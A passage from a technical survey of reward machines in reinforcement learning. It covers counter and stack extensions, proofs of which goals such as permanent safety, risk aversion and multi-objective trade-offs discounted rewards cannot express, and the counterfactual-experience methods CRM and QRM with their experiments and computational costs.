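
A short program could generate the larger machines. People would then have to check the program rather than the machine itself, since a table with a thousand states is hard to inspect.

The counter does not make the task easier to learn. On a floor with 100 cells and four actions, ten parcels require 12 × 400 = 4,800 Q-values with either machine, because the agent has to distinguish the same 12 situations. Bester proves a general version of this. If every episode has at most H steps, a finite machine can imitate a counting automaton by keeping a copy of each state for every combination of counter values. Counterfactual learning then gets the same information from each step with either machine.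 In a test with N between 1 and 3 and 100,000 training steps, the two learned at nearly the same rate. This weakens the earlier result in favour of counting automata, because that result depended on training a separate reward machine for each N. In a harder task with moving targets, the counting agent learned faster, but Bester attributes this to more training updates per step.

The imitating machine can be very large. With two counters that rise by at most 1 per step and episodes of 100 steps, it has 101² = 10,201 copies of each state. If the office never has more than three letters, 16 copies are enough, because each counter only takes values from 0 to 3. Bester also states that the imitating machine always has more states than the original, but this is true only of that construction, since a counting automaton that never uses its counters is already a reward machine. The construction also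 assumes one transition per step, so its bound does not hold for counters that encode a path through silent transitions.

In the maze, even a modest limit of ten outward moves requires a finite machine with a million states, which is too many for a designer to write out. A stack also makes it easy to show the agent only a small part of the memory. A finite machine could in principle do the same by showing only the last direction that the agent has yet to reverse, but somebody would first have to work out that direction for each state.

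A specification without a built-in limit can also apply to episodes longer than those used in training. A reward machine built for ten parcels has no state for the eleventh, while the counting automaton needs no change. The learned policy may not transfer, though, because a Q-table trained on up to ten parcels has no useful values for eleven. Policies whose only information about the stack is its top can avoid this problem. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents to make four deliveries, with the list of destinations on the stack, and tested them on eight. Agents that learned a separate sub-policy for each part of the task eventually completed all eight deliveries reliably, whether they observed one stack symbol or two.

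Finite machines still have an important advantage, because designers can combine them freely. Chen and colleagues run an automaton for a skill, such as mining diamonds, alongside one for a constraint, such as sleeping at night, and the result is another finite automaton. Their agent found a diamond and obeyed the constraint in all five trials. Two other agents, which wrote and ran ordinary program code, never did both in the same trial, even with added checks for the constraint.

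Stack machines do not combine this way. One stack machine can check that the numbers of letters and coffees match, and another can check that the numbers of coffees and deliveries match, but the office task requires both, and no machine with a single stack can express it. A stack machine does combine with any finite machine, because the pair has only one stack. The designer of the maze task could therefore add a rule against breaking decorations.

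## Which goals stay out of reach however much memory is added?

Counters and stacks let a reward machine store more information about each run, but the agent still maximises its expected discounted return. Some goals cannot be expressed this way, however much memory the machine has.

### Comparing kinds of objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic. They judged each by the policy orderings it can produce, which rank all policies from better to worse and may contain ties. One kind of objective can express another if it can produce every ordering the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Finding one ordering in one environment that only the other can produce is therefore enough to show that it cannot.

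This is a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward is always enough if the designer only wants one deterministic policy to be optimal and that policy depends only on the environment state. The reward can be 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Both groups still compare whole rankings, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

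Reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards, as the either-or task shows. Of the other 15 kinds of objective, 11 can express everything a reward machine can. The remaining four are incomparable with reward machines, meaning that each side can express an ordering that the other cannot:

- linear temporal logic (LTL);
- limit-average reward, the long-run average reward per step;
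- regularised reward, which adds a bonus or penalty for how the policy randomises its actions;
- a function applied to the expected return of a Markov reward.

One of the 11 more expressive kinds assigns a number to every infinite run of states and actions, and ranks policies by the average of these numbers. Reward machines are of this kind because a run determines every machine state and reward, and therefore the discounted total. The same is true of machines with counters, a stack or a complete record of the past, so adding memory never takes a machine outside this kind.

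The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose actions from the environment state alone, but an agent with a reward machine usually sees the machine state too. The negative results still hold for such agents, since an objective that misranks the stationary policies also misranks any larger set that contains them. Some positive results do not carry over. One of the 11 kinds ranks policies by their expected discounted number of visits to each transition. In the either-or task, an agent could choose its action in x by tossing a coin and take the opposite action in y, or it could toss a fresh coin in each state. Both policies have the same expected visit counts, but the machine gives the first a return of 4.74 and the second 2.37.

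### Staying safe for ever

LTLf, described earlier, applies to finite histories. LTL uses the same operators on infinite runs, so "always safe" means safe at every step, forever. An LTL objective scores a policy by the probability that a run of that policy satisfies the formula.

Suppose an agent starts in a safe room and can stay or leave at each step, but can never return. If it leaves with probability α per step, it is still in the room after n steps with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. This is 1 when α = 0, but for any other α it shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the agent eventually leaves with probability 1. Under the goal "never leave", α = 0 therefore scores 1 and every other α scores 0.

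Now suppose that a reward function pays 1 for every step the agent begins in the room. The expected return is

1 + γ(1 − α) + γ²(1 − α)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − α)).

| α | Probability of never leaving | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score jumps as soon as α rises above 0, while the return falls gradually. Subramani and colleagues proved that no reward machine can produce the jump when γ is below 1. To see why, let c be the size of the largest reward or penalty the machine can give, and compare an agent that leaves with probability α per step with one that always stays. Split their runs after n steps:

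- During the first n steps, the agent leaves with probability at most nα. If it doesn't leave, both agents have the same run and earn the same rewards. If it does, their discounted rewards differ by at most 2c / (1 − γ).
- After that, their discounted rewards differ by at most 2cγⁿ / (1 − γ), whatever happens.

The two expected returns therefore differ by at most

2c (nα + γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

We can make this as small as we like by choosing a large n and then a small enough α. With c = 1, γ = 0.9, n = 100 and α equal to one in a million, the difference is less than 0.003. So the return approaches the return for staying as α approaches 0. But "never leave" requires all policies with α above 0 to have the same return v. The return for staying must then also be v, so the machine cannot rank staying above the rest.

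The proof requires bounded rewards but assumes nothing about the machine's memory, so it also covers machines with counters or a stack, if they choose their rewards from a finite table. Rewards that grow without limit could produce the jump. Suppose the agent receives 1 at the start and a penalty of 1/γᵗ if it leaves at step t. Discounting reduces the penalty to exactly 1, so the total is 1 if the agent never leaves and 0 if it does. With γ = 0.9, the penalty at step 100 is already about 38,000.

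Removing the discount would also work. With γ = 1 and a single penalty of 1 for leaving, the expected total is 0 for staying and −1 for every other α. The discount is therefore the obstacle, not a lack of memory. Researchers usually keep γ below 1 in endless tasks because undiscounted totals can be infinite.

A designer may not want the LTL ranking anyway. It ranks an agent that stays for a thousand steps on average no higher than one that leaves at once. The discounted return is higher for agents that stay longer, and it is still highest for α = 0.

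### When discounting changes the best policy

Discounting can also lead the agent to choose the wrong policy. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general method can translate every LTL goal into a discounted reward machine whose optimal policies are also optimal for that goal, unless the method uses the environment's transition probabilities.

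For example, suppose an agent starts in a corridor and must never leave the building. Each step it waits there, it ends up outside with probability α. It can instead take a door that leads either to a permanently safe room or outside, each with probability 1/2. If α = 0, the agent should wait, since it stays inside with probability 1 instead of 1/2. If α is even slightly above 0, it should take the door, because waiting forever leads outside with probability 1.

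Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins inside, with γ = 0.9. When α = 0.001, waiting has an expected return of 9.91, while taking the door immediately has an expected return of 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5. The agent so prefers to wait, even though waiting gives it no chance of staying inside forever. A discount factor above about 0.999 would reverse the preference, but a smaller α would require one closer to 1.

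Every other discounted machine also fails for some α. To be right when α = 0, a machine must give waiting a higher return than the door. The return for the door does not depend on α, and by the argument above, the return for waiting hardly changes when α rises slightly. Waiting therefore still has the higher return for some α above 0, where the agent should take the door. The designer would have to choose the machine or the discount factor based on α, which the learner does not know in advance.

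### Rankings that LTL and average reward miss

LTL has its own limits, because a formula is either true or false of a run. Suppose an environment has one state and three actions, A, B and C, and a designer wants to rank "always A" above "always B", and "always B" above "always C". Each policy produces one run, so its score under any LTL formula is 1 or 0, and at least two of the three policies must tie. A reward machine with one state can give rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10, 0 and −10.

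Limit-average reward can produce the jump in the safe-room example. An agent that stays in the room forever averages 1 per step. For any α above 0, the agent eventually leaves the room and never returns, so its long-run average is 0. But limit-average reward cannot express preferences about how a run begins. If an agent can reach the same final state by an upper or a lower route and then stays there forever, any Markov reward gives both routes the same long-run average. A discounted reward can distinguish them by giving a reward of 1 for taking the upper route.

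This comparison uses limit averages of Markov rewards. A reward machine can instead record the agent's route in its state and give a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent took the upper route.

### From logic to average reward

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, combined average reward with reward machines to translate every LTL goal. Their method also covers all ω-regular goals, the counterpart of regular languages for infinite runs. Because an infinite run has no last state, an automaton for such a goal accepts or rejects the run according to which of the automaton's states it visits infinitely often.

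In one example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. With a Markov reward, a run in which the car visits once and then drives on for ever has the same long-run average reward as a run in which it never visits. A reward machine can use three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1 only if the car visits exactly once.

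For a general goal, the machine follows the goal's automaton and rewards the agent for reaching a set of product states where it can keep satisfying the goal forever. Rewarding every step in that set doesn't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the goal. Suppose an agent can wait in x or walk to y and back, and its goal is to visit y infinitely often. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step in x or y, an agent that waits in x forever earns the highest possible average reward without ever visiting y.

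Le and colleagues therefore choose a fixed routine that assigns one action to each product state in the set and keeps the agent satisfying the goal. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the routine, and no reward from its first deviation onward. In the example, the routine is to walk back and forth between x and y.

They proved that a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the goal, and that for any policy's probability of success, some policy earns an average reward at least that high. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of success, and any policy that achieves the first also achieves the second. Likewise, a policy with a nearly optimal average reward has a nearly optimal probability of success. But the translation does not preserve the ranking of all policies. An agent that pauses in x before each walk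 to y satisfies the goal but earns an average reward of 0, because it has left the routine.

To choose the routines, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. If the designer doesn't know this, the machine must record every transition it has seen and revise its routines when a new one occurs, so its size grows exponentially. For the petrol station, the construction needs four states if the designer knows the possible transitions. Otherwise it allows for 3 × 2 × 2²⁴ states, about 100 million, although the car could reach only a small share of them. The machine must also read complete environment steps, because Alur and colleagues had shown that no such translation exists for machines that read only labels.

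Le and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn an optimal policy for average reward by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k and the allowed failure probability is 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

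Nobody can tell in advance when that will be. In the corridor example, with a reward of 1 per step inside, the discounted return starts to favour the door at about round 1,000 if α is 0.001, and at about round 1,000,000 if α is 0.000001. Alur and colleagues proved that this uncertainty is unavoidable for safety goals. No algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, that the number of times it outputs a poor policy will stay within a limit that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. However many safe steps an agent has seen, α could still be slightly above 0. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, earlier LTL methods with optimality guarantees were impractical because they needed too much data and users could not tell how to set their key parameters.

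### Success in at least half of the runs

Other goals are out of reach because the agent averages reward over runs. Suppose a designer wants an agent to succeed with probability at least ½ and considers a higher probability no better. The agent chooses once between action A, which leads to success, and action B, which leads to failure. If p is the probability that it chooses A, all policies with p of at least ½ should tie and rank above the rest.

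Let f(A) and f(B) be the numbers that some objective gives to the two possible runs. The value of a policy is then

p f(A) + (1 − p) f(B).

Certain success must rank above certain failure, so f(A) must be greater than f(B). But p = ½ must tie with p = 1, which requires

½ f(A) + ½ f(B) = f(A),

and so f(A) = f(B). No choice of numbers meets both requirements. The argument allows any function on runs, so growing penalties and different discount factors don't help here. Nor does memory, because a record of one run contains no information about how often the policy succeeds in others.

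If the designer only needs an acceptable policy, a reward of 1 for success works, because the agent will choose p = 1. But suppose A uses one unit of fuel and B uses none, and the agent should use as little fuel as possible while succeeding at least half the time. The best policy is then p = ½. If the machine gives a reward of w for success and subtracts 1 for each unit of fuel, the expected reward is p(w − 1). The agent chooses p = 1 if w is above 1 and p = 0 if w is below 1. At w = 1 all policies tie, so no value of w makes p = ½ the only best policy.

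### Aversion to risk

A risk-averse agent may prefer a smaller certain reward to a gamble with a higher average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total reward, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate showed that Markov rewards cannot express such preferences in general. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, the discounted total of one must be a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. This rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions.

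Memory removes much of this limitation. Suppose an agent does two jobs and wants to maximise the average square root of its total undiscounted earnings. The first job pays 0 or 20, depending on luck. For the second, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 5 and a gamble that pays 11 or 0 with equal probability.

| Earned from the first job | Value of the certain 5 | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
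| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | ½√11 ≈ 1.66 |
| 20 | √25 = 5 | ½√31 + ½√20 ≈ 5.02 |

The agent should take the certain payment if it has earned nothing, and gamble if it has earned 20. A reward machine can have a state for each total earned so far and, at every step, give a reward equal to the increase in the total's square root. These rewards always sum to the square root of the final total. After a first payment of 20, the certain payment of 5 adds √25 − √20, or about 0.53, while the gamble adds either 1.10 or nothing, an average of 0.55.

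With discounting, the machine must also divide the increase at step t by γᵗ, so it has to track the time and the discounted total so far. If episodes have a maximum length, both take only finitely many values, and a finite machine can give exact rewards. In an endless task, the machine can track the first n steps and give zero reward afterwards. For a continuous function, the error shrinks as n grows, although policies with almost equal values may be ranked in the wrong order.

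Skalse and Abate mention an exception to their result, and it fits this explanation. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent cannot return to an earlier state until all rewards have stopped, a Markov reward can reproduce any function of the total. The current position in the tree determines the whole path to it, so the environment state already contains the memory that a machine would add.

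The approximation can fail for functions that are not continuous. Suppose an environment allows nine different steps, each with a different whole-number reward from 0 to 8, and γ = 0.1. The discounted total is then a decimal number whose digits list every step of the run. Subramani and colleagues used an encoding like this to prove that an arbitrary function of the discounted total can express anything that a function on runs can, including "never leave". They acknowledge that a real computer could not read all the digits because it stores numbers with limited precision.

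### Several objectives at once

Sometimes a designer has several reward functions and wants a rule for trading them off. Let J₁, …, Jₖ be a policy's expected returns under each of them. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on these returns only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Except in special cases, this excludes all four of the rules they examined:

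- maximise J₁ and use J₂ only to break ties;
- maximise the smallest of the returns;
- meet as many separate thresholds as possible;
- maximise J₂ once J₁ has reached a threshold.

Whether memory helps depends on whether the rule applies to each run or to averages over runs. Suppose a courier makes one delivery per run, to the north or the south of a city, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two districts' expected deliveries. Always going north or always going south gives one district 1 and the other 0, so the smaller number is 0. Choosing by coin toss gives each district ½, so it should rank above both. But if a function scores each run, however much memory it uses, the coin toss's expected score is the average of the other two scores and cannot exceed both.

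If each run contains many deliveries, the designer could instead want to maximise the smaller of the two districts' totals within each run. A reward machine can then track the difference between the totals and give a reward only when the smaller one rises, at least when runs have a maximum length. The courier would get a high reward by alternating between the districts. If it tossed a coin at the start of each run and served only one district, it would receive no reward, although each district would still get half of the deliveries on average.

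The tie-breaking rule fails for a different reason. Subramani and colleagues proved that no system of numerical scores can represent it. In their example, a policy takes one desired action with probability p and another with probability q. The policy with the higher p is always preferred, and q only breaks ties. If each policy had a score, the scores for a fixed p and varying q would span an interval, and the intervals for different values of p could not overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every p between 0 and 1 would have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. With only finitely many policies, the designer can avoid the problem by giving the first objective a large enough weight.

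### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also consider tasks that depend on what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Two buildings might differ only in whether a certain door locks behind the agent. If the agent goes through the door and never tries to return, it can have the same run in both buildings. A machine that reads only the run must then give the same reward in both, however much memory it has, even though the agent has broken the rule in only one.

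A Markov reward can express the task for any one building, but the designer must first work out which states the agent can return from. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward works in every environment, except in trivial cases where the task's dependence on the environment doesn't affect the ranking. A labelling function could supply the event "the agent can still return", but whoever writes it would need the same knowledge of the building.

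### Are these preferences reasonable?

One objection is that some of these goals are irrational, so it does not matter that reward machines cannot express them. It rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite number of outcomes. Preferences match the average of some utility function exactly when they form a complete, consistent ranking and satisfy two further axioms:

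- Independence: if you prefer one lottery to another, you still do after mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if lottery L is better than M, and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse.

If an environment has finitely many possible runs, each policy produces a probability distribution over them. Subramani and colleagues point out that, if we judge policies only by these distributions, any ranking that cannot be expressed by the expected value of a function on runs must violate the independence or continuity axiom. They therefore ask whether there is much to gain from more expressive objectives.

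The goal of succeeding at least half the time violates independence. It ranks certain success above certain failure, but mixing each half and half with certain success gives certain success and a 50% chance of success, which tie because both meet the goal. The goal of tossing a coin between districts violates the same axiom, because always going north and always going south are equally good, yet a mixture of them is better than either. The tie-breaking rule violates continuity, because it ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of success in the first objective above certain success in the second.

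The axioms also support weighted sums. Skalse and Abate compare their result with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the preferences of a group and of each of its members follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

But the objection does not apply to "never leave" or to risk aversion. Both assign a number to each run and rank policies by the average, so they already follow expected utility. Ruling them out requires further axioms about time, such as temporal γ-indifference, which Bowling and colleagues proposed. A designer who wants an agent to stay safe forever has good reason to reject an axiom that gives distant failures almost no weight.

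Some preferences that violate the axioms can also be defended. A city might think it fairer to give two districts an equal chance of a delivery than to always neglect one. A defender of expected utility could reply that the fairness of the draw is part of the outcome. Even so, a reward machine could not reward this kind of fairness, because a run records only which district the courier served, not the probability that it would have served the other.

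To pursue such goals, the designer has to change the learning algorithm instead of enlarging the machine. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for tie-breaking rules and for maximising one return subject to a threshold on another. They also suggest that an agent could improve its policy by following the gradient of the trade-off when the trade-off is a smooth function of the expected returns. But more expressive objectives may be harder to optimise, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method exists for the most expressive ones in general.

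## How can one experience train the agent for every machine state?

With ordinary Q-learning on the product state (s, u), an agent has to learn the way to the office separately with and without coffee. But an agent that can read the reward machine can work out what each step would have earned in any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this idea in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM).

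### One step of CRM

Suppose the agent takes action a in environment state s and arrives in s′. The agent then does four things:

1. It computes the label σ = L(s, a, s′).
2. For every non-terminal machine state ū, it looks up the next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, σ) and the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, σ). With a general reward machine, the reward is δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′).
3. It updates the Q-value for every ū:

   q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

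If ū′ is terminal or s′ ends the episode, the target is r̄ alone. The agent then continues from s′ and the machine state it has actually reached.

One of these experiences is real. The others are counterfactual, because they describe what would have happened if the machine had been in another state.

In the coffee task, let c be the corridor cell just west of the office. The agent has no coffee and moves east from c into the office. With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and all Q-values starting at 0, the updates are:

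| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New Q-value for moving east from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, needs coffee (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee (counterfactual) | t | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

The agent has learned nothing useful about getting coffee, but it has learned that this step earns a reward when it has coffee. The counterfactual experience ended in t, but the real episode continues.

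The new value then spreads backwards. Let b be the cell just west of c, and suppose the agent walks from b through c to the office three times, still without coffee. Its Q-values for moving east in u₁ change as follows:

| After walk | From b | From c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

On the second walk, the update for b uses the 0.5 already stored for c, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. When the agent later reaches b with coffee, its table already points to the office. With ordinary Q-learning, every entry for u₁ would still be 0, and the agent would have to find the office again. Experience gathered while carrying coffee also updates the entries for u₀. If the agent steps on a coffee station while carrying coffee, the experience for u₀ leads to u₁, so the agent learns something it can use to fetch coffee in later episodes.

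### Why the counterfactual experiences are valid

The environment's transitions do not depend on the machine state. An agent in c that moves east reaches the office with the same probability whether or not it has coffee, so the s′ it observes is a fair sample for every machine state. On the slippery floor described earlier, about 90% of the counterfactual experiences for u₁ earn 1 and the rest return to c. If the learning rate falls gradually, the Q-value approaches 0.9 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.99, which is the correct value for an agent with coffee, even if the agent has never carried coffee there.

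The assumption can fail, for example when a robot slips more often while carrying coffee but s records only its position. The pair (s, u) still determines the probabilities, so ordinary Q-learning on the product state works. CRM does not, because it would use steps taken without coffee to estimate how often the robot slips with it. The same problem arises whenever the machine state helps predict what the environment will do next, as it does in the perfect reward machines that Malegaonkar and colleagues studied. To use CRM safely, the designer has to put such information into s.

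Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that CRM preserves the convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning, again provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every product state. The original proof applies directly, because every experience, real or counterfactual, follows the transition probabilities of the product process. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, spell out the remaining conditions for a closely related algorithm. The rewards must be bounded, and the learning rates αₜ must lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

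Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞.

The first condition lets the estimates move as far as they need to, and the second makes random errors shrink toward zero. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the second condition, but this does no harm when each action always has the same result.

CRM also makes it easier to cover every combination of environment state, machine state and action often enough. Each step updates the agent's estimates for every machine state, so the agent only has to keep trying every action in every environment state, whatever state the machine is in.

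### Why the learner must be off-policy

The agent in the example chose its steps while looking for coffee, and it might have acted differently with coffee in hand. Q-learning can still use these steps because it is off-policy, and its target uses the best next action rather than the one the agent took. Suppose the target used the actual next action instead. If an agent without coffee walked from b to c and then turned back, the learner would lower its estimate of the value of reaching c with coffee. CRM therefore needs an off-policy method.

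CRM also works with deep Q-networks and DDPG. Both keep a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which they draw training examples, and CRM adds the counterfactual experiences to it. Deep Q-networks have no convergence guarantee, which Krug and Neider attribute to the combination of off-policy training, a neural network and targets that are themselves estimates.

### QRM, the earlier version

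In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues had presented the same idea as Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM. It keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ]

Here u′ and r are the next state and reward the machine gives from u. The best next action comes from the Q-function for u′, which links the separate Q-functions. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved convergence by showing that each of these updates is an ordinary Q-learning update on the product process.

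With tables, QRM and CRM are identical, since one table over all pairs (s, u) is equivalent to a separate table for each u. With neural networks, they differ because QRM trains one network for each machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In the ball-touching environment, known as water world, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a much larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units compared with six layers of 64 units for each QRM network. CRM is easier to add to existing algorithms. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test QRM on the simulated cheetah because it was unclear how to combine it with DDPG.

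Both methods can also share experience between tasks. Three of the office tasks in the 2018 paper had machines with 4, 4 and 5 states, so each step updated 13 Q-functions. An agent that wandered into the office while practising its patrol learned how to finish a delivery, even though it learned nothing useful about patrolling. If there are too many machine states to update at once, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested updating a random subset at each step.

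### The main experiments

The 2018 experiments always trained an agent on several tasks at once, so some readers thought QRM worked only in that setting. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested single tasks in their 2020 paper. They compared CRM with a plain learner, which used the same base algorithm on the product state without sharing experience across machine states, and with hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), which learns a separate sub-policy for each machine transition.

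In the office, the agent had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol the four marked locations. It had to avoid the decorations in every task, and it switched tasks after each episode. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally, far ahead of plain Q-learning. HRM improved faster at first but settled on worse policies. In another 60 runs with only the coffee-and-mail task, CRM still overtook the other methods, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller.

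CRM's lead was much larger in the Minecraft-like grid, where Toro Icarte and colleagues used ten tasks and ran six trials on each of ten random maps. Rewards are rarer there, and plain Q-learning was unlikely to find them. In water world, with two trials on each of ten maps, CRM again found the best policies, both when it learned ten tasks together and when it learned only to touch a red, a green and a blue ball in strict order.

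The clearest result came from a simulated cheetah trained to run laps between two points. It completed about 9 laps per episode with CRM and about 6 with HRM, averaged over 20 runs. Plain DDPG was no better than random, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. With CRM, reaching the wrong end of the track still produces a useful experience, because that arrival completes a lap in another machine state. The cheetah trained with CRM also learned to brake before each turning point, while the one trained with HRM ran at full speed and overshot.

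All these comparisons count environment steps, but CRM also makes more updates per step. In the neural-network experiments, its training batches grew in proportion to the number of machine states. Some of its lead could therefore come from extra training rather than extra information, and the experiments had no control to separate the two. Extra training is a less likely explanation for the cheetah, since more training on experiences with almost no lap rewards would probably not have taught it to run laps.

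### What the extra updates cost

For the coffee machine, CRM makes two updates per step instead of one. For the water-world task with 27 machine states, it makes 26, because the final state needs none. Toro Icarte and colleagues reported these average running times:

| Environment | Plain learner | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
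| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| Cheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |

Training on several tasks requires the most computation, because each step produces an experience for every state of every task's machine. For single tasks, the overhead is small on a graphics processor, which can handle a larger batch in parallel.

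Whether CRM's extra computation matters depends on how quickly and easily the agent can take a step. A physical robot moves slowly and wears out, so a few extra calculations per step are well worth making. In a fast simulator, plain Q-learning could take nearly 38 times as many steps as CRM in the same time on the ten Minecraft-like tasks. Comparing the two by running time would therefore favour CRM less than comparing them by steps.

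### When sharing does not help

CRM can only reuse what the agent has done, so it works well when an agent pursuing one goal often achieves another by accident. If the office door opened only for an agent carrying coffee, the agent could never enter without it, and CRM could not use early experience to learn that entering with coffee earns a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a second cheetah task that has this problem, a chain of positions with a reward only at the far end, and CRM was unreliable on it.

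Sharing experience is also useless when the environment state already records the agent's progress. Suppose s includes whether the agent is carrying coffee. A step taken without coffee then produces a counterfactual experience in which the machine is in u₁ but the agent has no coffee. That combination never occurs, so the update teaches the agent nothing, though it does no harm in tabular learning.

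*Do It for HER* (2026), by Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, uses a simulated car in a car park to show the difference between reusing experience and finding the goal. It combines CRM with hindsight experience replay (HER), which learns from failures by changing the goal. If the car was supposed to reach one spot but ended up at another, HER stores the trip again as a successful attempt to reach the second spot. CRM keeps the trip and changes the machine state. The combined method first copies each trip for the different machine states, then applies HER to every copy.

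Olivieri and colleagues ran four parking tasks 20 times each, with DDPG as the base learner. CRM beat plain DDPG on most of the tasks, but added little when the goal was hard to discover. On the hardest task, only CRM combined with HER learned a successful policy. HER alone cannot replace a reward machine because, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, it cannot express tasks such as running laps or avoiding objects on the way to a goal.

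How well CRM works also depends on the base algorithm. Sun and Lespérance (2023), in *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, combined CRM with three methods for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic learned better policies faster than DDPG, but DDPG was more stable. TD3 generally did worse than both.

In Krug and Neider's experiments, tabular QRM reached the best possible score on two tasks in an office grid of 15 by 11 cells, as the theory predicts. Each task required three visits in a fixed order. With neural networks on a continuous version of the office, QRM did well but not optimally. Ordinary Q-learning did badly, but it received only the agent's position and not the machine state, so it lacked the memory the tasks require. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of that memory from the benefit of sharing experience across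 machine states.

### Adding clocks

The number of counterfactual experiences can become unmanageable when the machine has more than its state to vary. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so that a taxi, for example, can earn a reward only if it picks up its passenger within 14 time units. The agent also chooses how long to wait before each action. One real step can then be used to generate counterfactual steps with other machine states, clock readings and waiting times.

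A clock that counts whole units up to 14 has 16 possible readings, 0 to 14 and "more than 14", so two such clocks have 16² = 256 pairs of readings. With 15 possible waiting times, this gives 3,840 combinations for each machine state. Roy and colleagues therefore use only clock readings close to the real ones, and only waiting times that allow the machine to make a transition. If each reading may differ from the real one by at most 2, at most 25 pairs remain. In their tests, agents consistently earned higher returns with these counterfactual experiences than without them.

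Changing the waiting time is valid only because, in their model, waiting does not affect where the next action leads. In moving traffic, a taxi that waits five time units may face different road conditions from one that leaves at once, so a step taken after one delay would be poor evidence about the same step after another.

### How much faster can learning be?

The convergence theorem promises an optimal policy eventually, but gives no time by which the agent will have a good one. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, analysed speed for a different kind of algorithm, which estimates the environment's transition probabilities and plans with them. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses by having to learn:

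regret after T steps = T g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where g* is the highest possible long-run average reward per step. If g* is 0.02 and the agent has collected 15,000 after a million steps, its regret is 5,000.

Their algorithm is given the reward machine but not the environment's transition probabilities. It counts how often each action in each environment state leads to each next state, and uses these counts to work out which transition probabilities are plausible. It then follows the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable of them. One set of counts serves every machine state because the environment's transitions do not depend on the machine state, the same fact that makes CRM valid.

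Let n be the number of environment states, k the number of actions and m the number of machine states. Let D be the diameter of the product process, the expected number of steps between its two most distant states when the agent takes the fastest route. For runs of moderate length, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bounds on regret are:

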